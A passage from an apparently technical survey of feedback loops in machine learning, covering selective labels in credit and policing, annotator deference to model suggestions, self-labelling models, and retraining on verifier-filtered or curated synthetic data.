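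Pombal and colleagues found a similar pattern with more than 500,000 real applications. They retrained the model over four steps, each time choosing a threshold that gave a 5% false positive rate on the recorded labels. For applicants in the older age group, the true rate rose from 8% to 30%. Setting separate thresholds to equalize the two age groups' recorded rates didn't stop the true rates from drifting apart. Dropping older training data seemed to narrow the gap between recorded and true rates but increased the disparity between the groups.

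Leaving the label out may be better than guessing it. Kozodoi and colleagues compared ten ways of training a credit model on data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. They measured how often each model ranked a randomly chosen bad loan as riskier than a randomly chosen good one. Ignoring rejected applicants gave 79.8%. Labelling them all as bad gave 66.8%, the worst result of the ten. The researchers' own method, which adds only the rejected applicants whose outcomes a model can predict confidently and uses those predictions as labels, reached 81.7%, a modest improvement over ignoring them.

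### Patrols and recorded crime

In predictive policing, labels are missing for places instead of people. A police department sends patrols to areas with many recorded incidents, then plans the next patrols using the incidents those patrols see and record. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this loop as draws from an urn of coloured balls.

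An urn holds a ball for each recorded incident, red for area A and black for area B. Every day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. The model assumes that a patrol discovers crime at the area's true rate, so every record is correct. The goal is to send patrols to each area in proportion to its share of crime.

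If the two areas have the same crime rate, the share of patrols going to A converges, but not necessarily to one half. The limit is random, with a beta distribution determined by the initial number of balls of each colour. With one ball of each, every split is equally likely. With a long history of records, the limit stays close to the initial share. For example, starting from 609 records in one area and 379 in the other, the first area would receive about 62% of patrols.

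With different crime rates, the limit is more extreme. Suppose a patrol finds crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. B then has 52.4% of the crime, but Ensign and colleagues prove that its share of patrols approaches 100%. When patrols are evenly divided, 52.4% of new records come from B. When B receives 52.4% of patrols, 54.8% of new records come from B, and its share of patrols continues to rise.

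This result concerns the limit, which can take a very long time to approach. In the basic urn, the number of records in B grows roughly as the 1.1th power of the number in A. Starting from equal counts, A's records would have to grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion before B had 90% of the total. Over any realistic period, the initial counts would matter much more than the difference in crime rates. The process speeds up when old records drop out, as they do in systems that train on recent data. In a simulation based on drug crime in Oakland, California, Ensign and colleagues deleted each record with a probability of 1% per round. Nearly all patrols ended up in the neighbourhood with the most recorded incidents, although it had only 56.7% of the two neighbourhoods' estimated crime.

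Reports from residents help because they arrive whether or not a patrol is present. If reports are accurate and count as much as incidents that officers discover, the formula from Ensign and colleagues gives B 53.6% of patrols in the example with crime rates of 10% and 11%, close to the correct 52.4%. The error is larger when crime rates differ more, and they note that real crime reports are uneven across areas.

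Their correction is to discard some records of incidents that patrols discover. After an officer finds a crime, the department draws a second ball and adds the new record only if the second ball has the other colour. If a share s of patrols goes to A, and the crime rates are λ_A and λ_B, the chances of adding a record on a given day are

- for A: s × λ_A × (1 − s)
- for B: (1 − s) × λ_B × s.

Both contain the factor s(1 − s), so new records arrive in the ratio λ_A to λ_B, however uneven the patrols are. When 90% of patrols go to A, the department discards 90% of the incidents found there and 10% of those found in B. In simulations, this brought patrols close to the correct shares in both the urn model and PredPol, a widely used policing program, though PredPol's predictions remained noisy.

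The correction works only while both areas still get some patrols and officers find crime at the true rate. If officers recorded more minor offences in A than in B for the same behaviour, the patrols would settle in proportion to those distorted records.

### Accepting some cases at random

A lender with a fixed threshold sees no outcomes below it, so it has no comparable cases to reweight. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) proves that retraining may never repair a threshold that starts too strict. Many learning methods change their decisions only when they make mistakes on the training data, so a model that predicts accepted cases perfectly will keep rejecting the people it used to reject. In a simulation with FICO scores, a new bank that initially lent only to people with scores of 650 or more ended up with a nearly useless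 lending rule, and collecting more data under the same threshold didn't help.

Kilbertus and colleagues show that the lender can avoid this trap by giving every kind of applicant some chance of acceptance. The lender then weights each outcome by one divided by that chance. If it accepts 5% of low-scoring applicants at random, each one accepted counts as 20 people. In the two-point example, this weighting restores the 90 to 10 balance between the types, and with enough data the next refit returns θ = 0.

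One policy that Kilbertus and colleagues tested accepts all applicants above the threshold and accepts those below it with a probability that falls with their score. They compared exploring policies like this one with a fixed threshold in a simulation of parole decisions, using rearrest records from Florida. The fixed threshold did slightly better at first, but after about 100 of the 200 rounds the exploring policies had the higher accumulated benefit. The researchers caution that the Florida records probably have selective labels themselves.

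These experiments can be expensive. Monedo approved 1,967 loans at random, and 66% went bad, compared with 39% of the loans it approved normally. That is about 530 more bad loans than the same number of normal approvals would have produced. A lender can reduce the cost by accepting fewer of the applicants it would normally reject, but the estimates become noisier because each accepted applicant carries more weight. If an applicant had a 1% chance of acceptance, for example, their default counts as 100 defaults in the estimate.

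In other settings, the experiment can harm people who didn't agree to it. As Kilbertus and colleagues point out, fully random parole decisions would mean releasing defendants by a coin flip. Even a small chance of release for everyone raises ethical questions that a lender doesn't face.

The experiments may also have to continue indefinitely. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, finds that a decision-maker who wants the best long-run average result, unlike one who discounts future rewards, should always keep some chance of acceptance. This holds even when people don't react to the model. When they do react, a random sample describes the population shaped by the previous model, so the lender needs new random acceptances after each deployment that changes who applies or how they behave.

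## Labels influenced or written by the deployed model

Even when a lender accepts an applicant and later learns whether they repaid, the recorded label may depend on the model. A reviewer deciding whether a late payer counts as a defaulter may see the model's risk score, and an annotator may only have to confirm or change a label that the model suggests. The next model then learns partly from the previous model's predictions. Some model owners use the predictions as labels without any human review.

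### An evaluator who leans on the model

The biased coin from the first section can show what deference does to the loop, with an extension that Perdomo and colleagues do not make. Suppose the evaluator's record gives weight λ to the model's prediction and weight 1 − λ to the true chance of heads, and then adds an error b. The recorded chance of heads is

1/2 + [(1 − λ)(μ + εθ) + λθ + b]X.

The best fit after deploying θ is the expression in square brackets. Setting it equal to θ gives the stable point

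θ = μ/(1 − ε) + b/((1 − λ)(1 − ε)).

Each refit multiplies the remaining distance to this point by λ + (1 − λ)ε. The table uses the earlier values, μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25.

| Weight on the model, λ | Contraction factor | Rounds to cut the distance below 1% | Stable point with b = 0 | Stable point with b = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.267 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 10 | 0.267 | 0.400 |
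| 0.7 | 0.775 | 19 | 0.267 | 0.489 |
| 1 | 1 | Never | Every model | None: θ rises by 0.05 a round up to its limit of 0.5 |

With b = 0, partial deference slows the loop but doesn't change its endpoint, 0.267. At that point the model's prediction equals the true chance of heads, so any mixture of the two does too. With complete deference, the record repeats the prediction, so every model is a fixed point.

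An added error makes deference much more harmful. With deference λ = 0.5 and an added error b = 0.05, an owner who starts at the true stable point of 0.267 gets refits of 0.317, 0.348 and 0.367, which eventually settle at 0.4. The model then predicts heads at X = +1 with probability 0.9, and the recorded labels match this prediction, but the true chance is 0.8. The evaluator's added error accounts for five of the ten percentage points of overstatement. The other five arise because the evaluator's deference passes half of the model's overstatement back into the labels.

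This error happens to lower the true loss, as in the earlier coin example. With b = −0.05, the loop would settle at 0.133 and the loss would rise from 0.179 to 0.206.

The error is magnified only if it enters after the evaluator's judgement is mixed with the prediction. For example, a reviewer might settle on a figure with the model's help and then round it up to be safe. If the judgement is already off by b before the mixing, the error gets the weight 1 − λ, like the rest of the judgement, and the stable point is (μ + b)/(1 − ε), or 0.333, for any λ below 1.

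Heavy deference can also make refitting look as if it has converged when it hasn't. With λ = 0.9 and b = 0, the first refit from θ = 0 gives 0.02, although the stable point is 0.267. The deployed model appears to fit its data almost perfectly because the data are mostly its own predictions. Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*, study this kind of loop through the distribution of residuals, the differences between recorded and predicted values. They give conditions under which this distribution collapses onto zero, and others under which it spreads out without limit. Measured error may therefore shrink towards zero only because the model is learning its own output.

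### How much people defer

Annotators sometimes rely heavily on a model's suggestions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran a preregistered experiment in which 410 annotators assigned themes to excerpts from recorded conversations. In the main part, five people labelled each of 200 excerpts about health and vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Without suggestions, the majority chose 40% of the labels that the language model GPT-4 had assigned. When annotators saw GPT-4's labels, the share rose to 81–87%, depending on the display. The suggestions made annotators more confident but not faster.

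GPT-4's measured performance rose too, although its labels stayed the same. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that are right with the share of right labels it finds, was 0.47 against the unassisted majorities and 0.79 against the assisted ones. The conclusions someone might draw from the conversations also changed, because "Basing decisions on data" went from 4 excerpts to 19 and became one of the more common motives for a decision about vaccination. The experiment shows that an owner who tests a model on labels its suggestions have influenced will overestimate how well it matches people's independent judgement. It can't show that the assisted labels were worse, because the task is subjective and has no answer key.

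*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) comes close to estimating λ. Participants in a pathology experiment made one estimate alone and another while seeing an AI prediction. In a regression on the second estimate, the AI's prediction had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the participant's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. In the coin example, those weights would multiply b by about 3.8 and 1.4. People seem to defer less to bad advice, but a weight of 0.30 isn't negligible. Part of the difference may come from the second look, which could move estimates towards the truth without the AI's help.

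Suggestions don't always distort the labels. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) studied people marking unusual events in videos and found that pre-filled annotations made them more consistent about where an event began and ended. Their classifications stayed as close to the group consensus as they were without help. But comparing classifications with the consensus would miss an error that the whole group shares.

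Reference labels can have the same problem when they come from the data that trained the model. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), by Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 51 high-school students judged 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, with and without a deliberately imperfect classifier trained on a public repository's labels. The students' accuracy against those labels was 60.4% without the classifier and 65.3% with it. Against an independent panel of one radiologist and two trainees, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8% on the 27 images the panel considered clear, which was not a statistically significant gain. The panel is an imperfect standard because its members often disagreed before discussion, and 27 images is a small sample. Still, the gain against the repository's labels was concentrated on images the panel considered indeterminate.

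One precaution is to ask people for a judgement before showing them the model's prediction, as *WhoSaidIt* (2026) does in a study of annotation in several languages. In that study, the labels people first assigned were usually right, but for most categories people missed a large share of the cases, often about half. The language model found some of those, so an owner might not want to hide the model entirely. Keeping the first judgement as the label gives λ = 0, which removes the magnification of b but not b itself. The owner can then use later disagreements with the model to look for omissions.

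### Predictions that bring about their own labels

A prediction can also affect the outcome that later becomes the label. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulates an intensive care unit in which a model predicts which patients will die. Doctors who trust a false alarm may give palliative care instead of treatment, and the patient then dies. The record shows a death, and the next model learns that similar patients are at high risk.

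This label is correct in the sense of the convergence theorems, because the patient did die. It is wrong if the target is the patient's risk under treatment, which is what the doctors needed to know. Checking the hospital's records wouldn't reveal the problem. Adam and colleagues could measure it because they simulated the label changes and kept the original outcomes for testing.

Their data covered about 31,000 intensive care stays, in which roughly 10% of patients died. The initial model had a false positive rate of 20%, so it flagged a fifth of the patients who would survive. With full trust, each of these false alarms was recorded as a death before the next update. The simulated hospital reset the threshold at every update to keep the false positive rate at 20% on the recorded labels, but the true rate kept rising. Pombal and colleagues found a similar result at the bank that recorded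 blocked applications as fraud.

In one test with 50 updates, the model's ability to rank patients by risk barely changed while its false positive rate climbed. An owner who monitored only the ranking would have missed the deterioration. In another test, over two decades at the simulated hospital, a model that was never updated outperformed one updated on the affected labels. Updating was clearly better when the labels were unaffected.

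Lower trust slowed the rise in false alarms. But this kind of partial deference is worse than the coin's with b = 0, because it creates a systematic error of its own. A false alarm can turn a survival into a death, but a missed warning never turns a death into a survival. If doctors follow half of all alarms, a flagged group with a true death rate of 30% has a recorded rate of 30% plus half of the remaining 70%, or 65%.

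In a later paper, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), Adam, Chang and colleagues formulate this loop as repeated risk minimization and examine what makes it worse. Three of their findings fit the earlier theory.

- Flexible models deteriorated faster. With an initial false positive rate of 20%, a network with four hidden layers lost accuracy much more quickly than logistic regression. With clean labels and enough data, the same network was the better model.
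- Random corrections helped more than an equal reduction in false alarms. A model with a 20% false positive rate, half of whose errors never reached the labels, held up better than one with a 10% rate whose errors all did. The lower rate removed only the errors around the threshold, whereas the random corrections were spread evenly over all the model's errors.
- Wrong labels were hard to find. Three methods for spotting them did no better than chance on a credit dataset, presumably because labels that follow the model's predictions look normal to a similar model.

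In the hospital simulation, it worked best to drop from the new data every case the model had flagged, even though this also removes the deaths that the model predicted correctly. Colacci (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, likewise suggests removing outcomes that the deployed model may have affected. These simulations describe a bad case, since the later paper mostly assumes that every false alarm becomes a label. It recommends that real hospitals record some clinicians' opinions before those clinicians see the prediction.

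### An admissions model that labels its own applicants

When human labels are expensive, a model's owner can have it label most of the new data. Xie and Zhang (2024), in *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents*, study a college that does this in a yearly loop with applicants who respond to the model.

1. Applicants see last year's classifier. Those who can reach its threshold at a worthwhile cost raise their features just enough to be accepted.
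2. The college makes its decisions with the current classifier and stores those decisions as labels: "qualified" for everyone it accepted and "unqualified" for everyone else.
3. Human annotators label a much smaller sample drawn from the population as it was before anyone responded.
4. The college adds both sets to all its earlier training data and fits the next classifier.

When applicants raise their features, their chance of being qualified rises too, so they are not gaming the classifier. The relationship between features and qualification never changes. The problem arises near the threshold, where the model labels every applicant with a 60% chance of being qualified as qualified. In a small example from the paper, two of the four people in the initial training set are qualified. Four new applicants respond to the classifier and three become qualified, but the model labels all four as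 qualified. After the college adds them and two human-labelled cases to the training set, seven of the ten labels are positive.

A training set with more positive labels produces a more lenient classifier, which accepts more people and writes more positive labels. Xie and Zhang prove, under their assumptions, that the expected acceptance rate rises over time and approaches 1 if the ratio of human to model-written labels is low enough. They give no formula for that threshold, but a small share of human labels does little to offset the model's. For example, if a college adds 100 human and 2,000 model-written labels a year and its model accepts everyone, over 95% of the new labels will be "qualified" even if the human annotators reject every case.

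The rise seems to depend on how the model generalizes. If the model fitted each feature value separately, the new data would give no reason to lower the threshold, because the college labels everyone it rejects as unqualified and so adds no positive labels below the old threshold. A logistic regression fits one smooth curve, so a cluster of positive labels at the threshold can also raise the scores of people just below it.

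Meanwhile, the applicants may become less qualified. As the threshold falls, fewer people have to improve to get in, and those who still have to improve can do so by less. Xie and Zhang give conditions under which the share of qualified applicants falls every year after the first response, for example when features are uniformly distributed and the chance of being qualified rises linearly. The share never falls below its level before anyone responded.

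They call the difference between the acceptance rate and the share of qualified applicants the "classifier bias". Under the same conditions, this bias grows over time when annotators are too generous, and even when their labels are unbiased. If annotators are too strict, it shrinks at first because the growing leniency offsets their strictness, but it may grow again later. A gap between the two rates isn't always a mistake, since an accurate classifier with a threshold of one half would accept everyone in a group whose members each have a 60% chance of being qualified. But here the gap widens because of the labels, with no change in how features relate to qualification.

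The experiments used 2,000 model-written and 100 human labels in each of 15 rounds. By the end, human labels, including the initial set, made up about a tenth of the training data. In one simulation, applicants had two normally distributed features, and half were qualified at the start. Annotators overstated one group's chance of being qualified by 0.1 and understated the other's by the same amount. On average over 100 runs, the acceptance rate rose and the share of qualified applicants fell in both groups after applicants first responded to the classifier. The same happened in a simulation based on German credit records. Neither dataset met all the conditions of the theorems. When applicants didn't respond to the classifier, the rates were much steadier.

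### Drawing labels from predicted probabilities

Xie and Zhang's proposed remedy changes only how the model assigns labels. The model labels each person as qualified with the probability it predicts for them, instead of labelling everyone above the threshold as qualified. Of 100 applicants with a predicted chance of 60%, about 60 get a positive label.

The table shows one year's new labels for applicants with the same features and a true chance of 60%, assuming that the current model has learned the annotators' frequencies and that the same features appear in both samples.

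| Positive share among human labels | How the model writes labels | Positive share among all 2,100 new labels |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (correct) | Accept-or-reject decision | 98.1% |
| 60% (correct) | Random draw | 60% |
| 70% (too generous) | Accept-or-reject decision | 98.6% |
| 70% (too generous) | Random draw | 70% |

If 60% of the training labels for people with certain features are positive, a model that has learned this adds labels in the same proportion, so the proportion does not change. Xie and Zhang prove this for every feature value by induction over the rounds. It holds even though applicants respond to the model, because their response changes how many people have each set of features but not how the model labels people with those features.

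The model stabilizes on the human annotators' judgement, including their bias. If the annotators overstate an applicant's chance by ten percentage points, so does every later model. Xie and Zhang acknowledge that their method cannot correct this. When annotators favour one of two otherwise identical groups, randomly drawn labels preserve the gap in acceptance rates indefinitely. With accept-or-reject labels, the gap eventually closes, but only because the model comes to accept everyone.

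The model produces 2,000 of each year's 2,100 new labels, so λ in the coin formula is about 0.95. The human labels in the mixture include the annotators' bias, so the loop preserves that bias without magnifying it. With no new human labels, λ would be 1 and nothing would correct the sampling errors that accumulate from year to year.

### Calibration as the condition for stability

The idea of drawing labels at random comes from *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022), which studies models trained on internet data that includes earlier models' output. Its example is a set of indistinguishable photographs of female health workers, two thirds of whom are nurses and one third doctors. The most accurate prediction for each photograph is "nurse". If the model tags new photographs this way and they enter the training data, the share labeled "nurse" grows. A model that tags a random two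 thirds as nurses is less accurate but leaves the share unchanged.

In their model, each round adds m human-labelled and k model-labelled cases to the data, and the mix of images or prompts stays the same. They track a statistic such as the share of images labelled "nurse". A training method is "consistently calibrated" with error δ if, on average, this statistic differs by at most δ between the model's labels and its training labels. The requirement covers every possible labelling of the same inputs, because the labels change as the loop runs. If δ doesn't grow as the dataset does, the statistic never moves further from its value in the human-labelled data than

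((m + k)/m) × δ.

The coin formula gives the same multiple. The model supplies a share λ = k/(m + k) of the new labels, so 1/(1 − λ) equals (m + k)/m. If the population does not respond to the model, ε is zero, and an error b added after the mixing grows to b/(1 − λ). Here the training method adds that error each time it fits a new model to the mixed labels. If 80% of new labels come from the model, the final error can be five times the calibration error. With the admissions experiment's proportions, the multiple could be 21, so a calibration error of one percentage point could grow to 21 points.

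Taori and Hashimoto tested this on CIFAR-5m, a set of five million computer-generated images in ten categories, which they rebalanced so that half the images showed dogs. They started with 50,000 labelled images and added 5,000 more in each of 90 rounds.

| Share of new labels written by the model | Change in the share predicted to be dogs | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.3 percentage points | +2.4 percentage points |
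| 80% | +0.8 percentage points | +1.6 percentage points |

Accuracy and bias both rose, because the larger dataset made the classifier better overall while the model-written labels pushed it slightly towards dogs. An owner who tracked only accuracy, even measured against correct labels, would have seen steady improvement. The bias stayed small although the classifier always chose its top prediction. Classifiers that fit their training data almost perfectly often reproduce the mix of labels among similar, uncertain cases, so they behave somewhat as if drawing labels at random.

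A second image task had no such protection. In photographs of activities where about 70% of the people were women, the first model labelled 90% as women. With a calibration error of 20 percentage points, the theorem allows that share to reach 100%. After 16 rounds, the share was 95% when the model wrote half of the new labels and 97% when it wrote 80% of them. For activities with mostly men, the labels shifted towards men.

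Taori and Hashimoto found a similar contrast in language models. They repeatedly trained a small model on its own sentence completions and some human text, and counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive writing. Over 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks per completion rose from 0.4 to 0.6 when the model sampled its words, and from 2.5 to 5.7 when it searched for the most likely text. The second increase exceeded the estimated bound, which used the first model's calibration error to estimate δ. Anyone running a deployed model would have to make a similar estimate, so the estimated bound is a useful guide but isn't guaranteed to hold.

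The theorem measures change from the human-labelled data, which is the right standard for these experiments. If the human labels are biased, a well-calibrated loop will still stay close to them.

### When no new human labels arrive

*Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) analyses gradual self-training, in which humans label only the initial data. The population then shifts a little each round for reasons unrelated to the model. In each round, the current model labels the new data, and a new model trains on those labels.

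Refitting a model on its own labels can work well when the classes are far apart. Suppose one class is at −1 and the other at +1, with the boundary at 0, and both classes move 0.6 to the right each round.

1. After the first shift the groups are at −0.4 and 1.6. The old boundary still labels them correctly, and refitting moves it to the midpoint, 0.6.
2. After the second shift they are at 0.2 and 2.2. The boundary at 0.6 is still correct, but the original boundary at 0 would have put both groups in the same class.

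If the groups had moved 1.2 all at once, the first model would have labelled everyone positive, and further rounds could not have separated the groups again. Kumar and colleagues classified gender in American yearbook portraits spanning many decades. They reached about 84% accuracy by adapting step by step and about 77% by adapting directly to the most recent photographs.

Hard labels, which give each case the model's top prediction, are useful here, although they caused the drift in the admissions loop. If the labels were instead the old model's probabilities, or random draws from them, refitting would reproduce those probabilities at every feature value, so the model would stay the same while the population shifted. Hard labels let the boundary move into the new gap between the groups. The admissions loop had no such gap, because applicants gathered at the threshold and many of them were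 unqualified.

The error bound of Kumar and colleagues grows quickly with the number of rounds. Their loss L is 1 for a wrong prediction and falls to 0 as a correct prediction's margin (the distance of its score from the boundary) rises to 1. If no point moves more than ρ in a round and the model's weights have length at most R, no score changes by more than ρR, which must be below 1.

1. The old model mislabels a point after the shift only if its margin was at most ρR beforehand. Every such point already had a loss of at least 1 − ρR, so the share of wrong labels is at most L/(1 − ρR).
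2. The new model fits these labels at least as well as the best available classifier does. That classifier's loss on them is at most its own true loss plus the share of wrong labels.
3. To get from the new model's loss on these labels to its true loss, one has to add the share of wrong labels again.

Ignoring sampling error and the best classifier's own loss, the loss can grow by a factor of up to 2/(1 − ρR) each round. If ρR = 0.2, the factor is 2.5, so an initial loss of 1% could reach 98% after five rounds. The bound is pessimistic, since it allows the loss to double each round even when the population doesn't change.

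*Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Li and Zhao, 2022) replaced this multiplication with addition. The old model's predictions match all the labels it wrote, so a new model fitted to them should differ from it only by sampling error. The rest of the added error comes from the shifts. After T rounds with n cases each, the error is at most the initial error plus terms proportional to TΔ and T/√n, where Δ is the average distance between successive populations, and a smaller term that shrinks as the total amount of data grows. If each round adds one percentage point, five rounds raise the error from 1% to 6%.

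Neither result covers people who move to be accepted. If the group at −1 can reach the boundary at 0, its members will stop just past it, and the model will label them positive along with the group at +1. This movement exceeds the margin that the first bound relies on. Without new human labels, retraining cannot reveal that the two groups differ.

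## Training on outputs that an imperfect verifier accepts

An owner who can't afford new labels may still be able to afford to have answers checked, since judging an answer often costs less than writing a correct one. The owner can then train the model on its own outputs, discarding those that fail the check. This loop has three steps.

1. The current model generates a batch of outputs.
2. A verifier, which may be a person, a program or another model, accepts or rejects each one.
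3. The owner trains the next model on the accepted outputs and returns to step 1.

Without the verifier, every model is a fixed point of the loop, as with the fully deferential evaluator in the coin example. Sampling errors still build up from round to round and can degrade the model, a problem known as model collapse. A verifier adds outside information that can stop the collapse, but it also selects one of the fixed points, and its errors affect which one.

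### A verifier with a centre

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, work this out for linear regression. The true relationship is y = xᵀθ* + ξ, where θ* holds the true coefficients and ξ is normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The owner fits a first model to real data, then uses it to generate new values of y, with fresh noise added. The verifier has its own idea of the coefficients, centred on θ_c, and accepts a generated pair (x, y) if

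|y − xᵀθ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c.

The constant σ_c allows for noise. The radius r measures how lenient the verifier is, and the distance Δ between θ* and θ_c is the verifier's bias. Yi and colleagues assume that θ* lies within r of θ_c, so the verifier's range of possible coefficients includes the true ones. The owner learns only whether the verifier accepts each pair.

Their Theorem 4.1 describes repeated rounds. If the model has d coefficients and round j yields n_j accepted outputs for each of them, there is a constant ρ below 1 such that

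E‖θ̂ₖ − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ²ᵏ E‖θ̂₀ − θ_c‖² + dσ² Σ ρ^(2(k−j)−1)/n_j,

where θ̂ₖ is the model after k rounds and the sum runs from j = 0 to k − 1. The first term shrinks with every round, and the second disappears if the number of accepted outputs keeps growing. The model then converges to θ_c. The true coefficients θ* don't appear in the bound at all, and the real data matter only through the starting point.

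### Why strictness changes the speed but not the limit

The proof treats each coefficient separately, so a one-dimensional example can explain it. Suppose the model has a single parameter, the mean m of its outputs, with σ = 1. The verifier accepts outputs between c − w and c + w. If m is below c, this range cuts off more low outputs than high ones. The accepted outputs therefore average more than m, and refitting moves m up towards c. m stops moving only when the range cuts off equal amounts on both sides, which happens at m = c for any w.

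If two models differ by a small amount, their refits differ by that amount multiplied by the variance of the accepted noise. This variance is below 1 because the verifier has cut off the tails, so the refit is a contraction. Its largest value, ρ, occurs when m = c. A narrower accepted range cuts off more of the tails, which makes ρ smaller and convergence faster.

The following table shows a case where the true mean is 0, the model starts out perfect, and the verifier is centred on 1. Each round has enough outputs to make sampling error negligible.

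| Half-width w | Share of a perfect model's outputs accepted | ρ | Mean after 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 0.29 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| No verifier | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The most lenient verifier rejects only about 2% of a perfect model's outputs and would probably look very reliable in an audit. But most of those rejections are on the same side. When a verifier is biased like this, leniency only slows the shift, and after enough rounds the model moves just as far as it does with the strictest verifier.

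The two-sided range is essential for convergence. Yi and colleagues also consider a verifier that rejects only outputs above some limit. Every round then lowers the mean and nothing raises it again, and they prove that it eventually falls below any fixed value. This may take a very long time, because the drift slows sharply as fewer outputs reach the limit.

### A good first round and a bad limit

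None of this means that filtering is a bad idea. A model fitted to limited real data has sampling error, and even a biased verifier can remove some of it. Suppose the owner starts with n₀ real observations and keeps n₁ accepted outputs in the first round. Let b and v be the mean and variance of the noise that the verifier would accept from a perfect model. In one dimension with σ = 1, and leaving out a small term for skewness, Theorem 3.1 of Yi and colleagues gives a mean squared error of about

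b² + v²/n₀ + v/n₁,

compared with 1/n₀ before filtering. Since v is below 1, filtering reduces the variance inherited from the real data. The cost is the bias b². The last term is new sampling error, which the owner can make as small as desired by generating more outputs.

For example, with 100 real observations, a half-width of 2 and a centre that is off by 0.2, the original squared error is 0.010. After one round with many outputs, it falls to 0.008. It is back to about 0.010 after two rounds, rises to 0.014 after three, and approaches 0.2² = 0.04, four times the original error. Stopping after the first round would have been best, but the owner can't tell that from the accepted outputs.

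A model trained on more real data needs a better verifier. With 10,000 real observations, the original error is only 0.0001, and one round of retraining with the same verifier makes it more than 20 times larger. A verifier that greatly improves a poorly trained model can therefore harm a well-trained one.

Even with a perfectly centred verifier (b = 0) and unlimited outputs, one round reduces the error in this example only to about 60% of its original value. Eliminating the error takes repeated rounds.

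### Simulations, digits and summaries

Yi and colleagues checked the theorem in a 60-round simulation with θ_c at a distance of 1 from θ*. The number of outputs grew from 100 to 5,500. The model converged to θ_c, and did so faster with a stricter verifier. When the verifier was unbiased, filtered retraining consistently did better than unfiltered retraining. The results were similar when they drew the features at random instead of along fixed directions, and when they changed the shape of the verifier's range.

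Their second experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained an image generator on only 500 real images. The verifier was a separate network trained to tell real digits from generated ones. In each of 40 rounds, they kept the 10% of generated images of each digit that the verifier rated most realistic. They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when generated images are more like real ones. The best generator reached an FID of 21.17, close to the 17.56 of one trained on all 60,000 real images. Without a verifier, quality got much worse.

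This is an impressive result for a generator trained on 500 real images. However, the strongest verifier was trained on all 60,000, so it passed on information from images outside the generator's training set. Verifiers trained on fewer real images gave smaller gains, and with the weaker ones, performance plateaued early or even declined.

The reversal that the theory predicts also appears in the negative evidence lower bound for the same kind of generator. This measures how well the generator accounts for real test images, and lower is again better. Over 50 rounds, it improved for roughly the first 10 to 15 and then worsened, ending at about 111, compared with 92 for a generator trained on all the real images. Generating more images per round sped up the early gains but led to nearly the same final value. FID, however, kept improving in the later rounds. The verifier judged whether individual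 images looked real and could not reward variety, so it isn't surprising that sharpness improved while coverage of the real digits got worse.

In the third test, a small language model with 135 million parameters summarized the news articles in its training set, and the researchers kept the 12.5% of summaries that shared the most words with the reference summaries. Over 15 rounds, the model's score on test articles rose and then levelled off, whereas without filtering it fluctuated around its initial value. Because the verifier relied on reference summaries, the test shows that filtering by correct labels helps, but not how a biased verifier would affect the model.

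### Curators who pick a favourite

Many verifiers choose between outputs instead of checking each one against a standard. Image generators such as Midjourney offer four pictures for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. Datasets of the enlarged pictures record what users liked. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, study what happens when the next model trains on such picks.

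In their model, the curator sees K outputs and chooses output x with probability proportional to e^(r(x)), where r(x) is the curator's reward for it. When K is large, one round changes the probability of each output from p_t(x) to

p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) × e^(r(x)) / E[e^(r)].

The factors multiply from round to round, so even a small preference can come to dominate the outputs. If the curator's reward for one kind of picture is 0.1 higher than for all others, the odds of that kind grow by about 10.5% per round. Starting from 1% of outputs, it makes up 60% after 50 rounds and 99.6% after 100. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the loop converges to producing only the outputs with the highest reward among those the first model had some probability of producing.

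The owner doesn't need to know r or intend to maximize it. After t rounds with large K, the model is the same as one trained by RLHF with a penalty of weight 1/t on departures from the original model. As this penalty fades, the model converges to whatever the curators like best, whether that is correct answers or something they like slightly better.

The experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with a classifier's scores as the reward. When the reward was the probability that an image showed an airplane, the generator produced almost only airplanes within ten rounds. When the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever category it chose, it was not tied to a particular category, but the mix of categories still grew increasingly uneven because the classifier was more confident about some than others.

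Adding real data to every round limits the damage. If each round uses λ curated outputs for every real one, and λ is below 1/(K − 1), the model's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the real data never exceeds −log(1 − λ(K − 1)). With four options per choice (K = 4), the condition holds when curated outputs make up less than a quarter of the training data. In the confidence experiment, a mix of two thirds real and one third curated images kept the categories roughly balanced while the average reward still rose.

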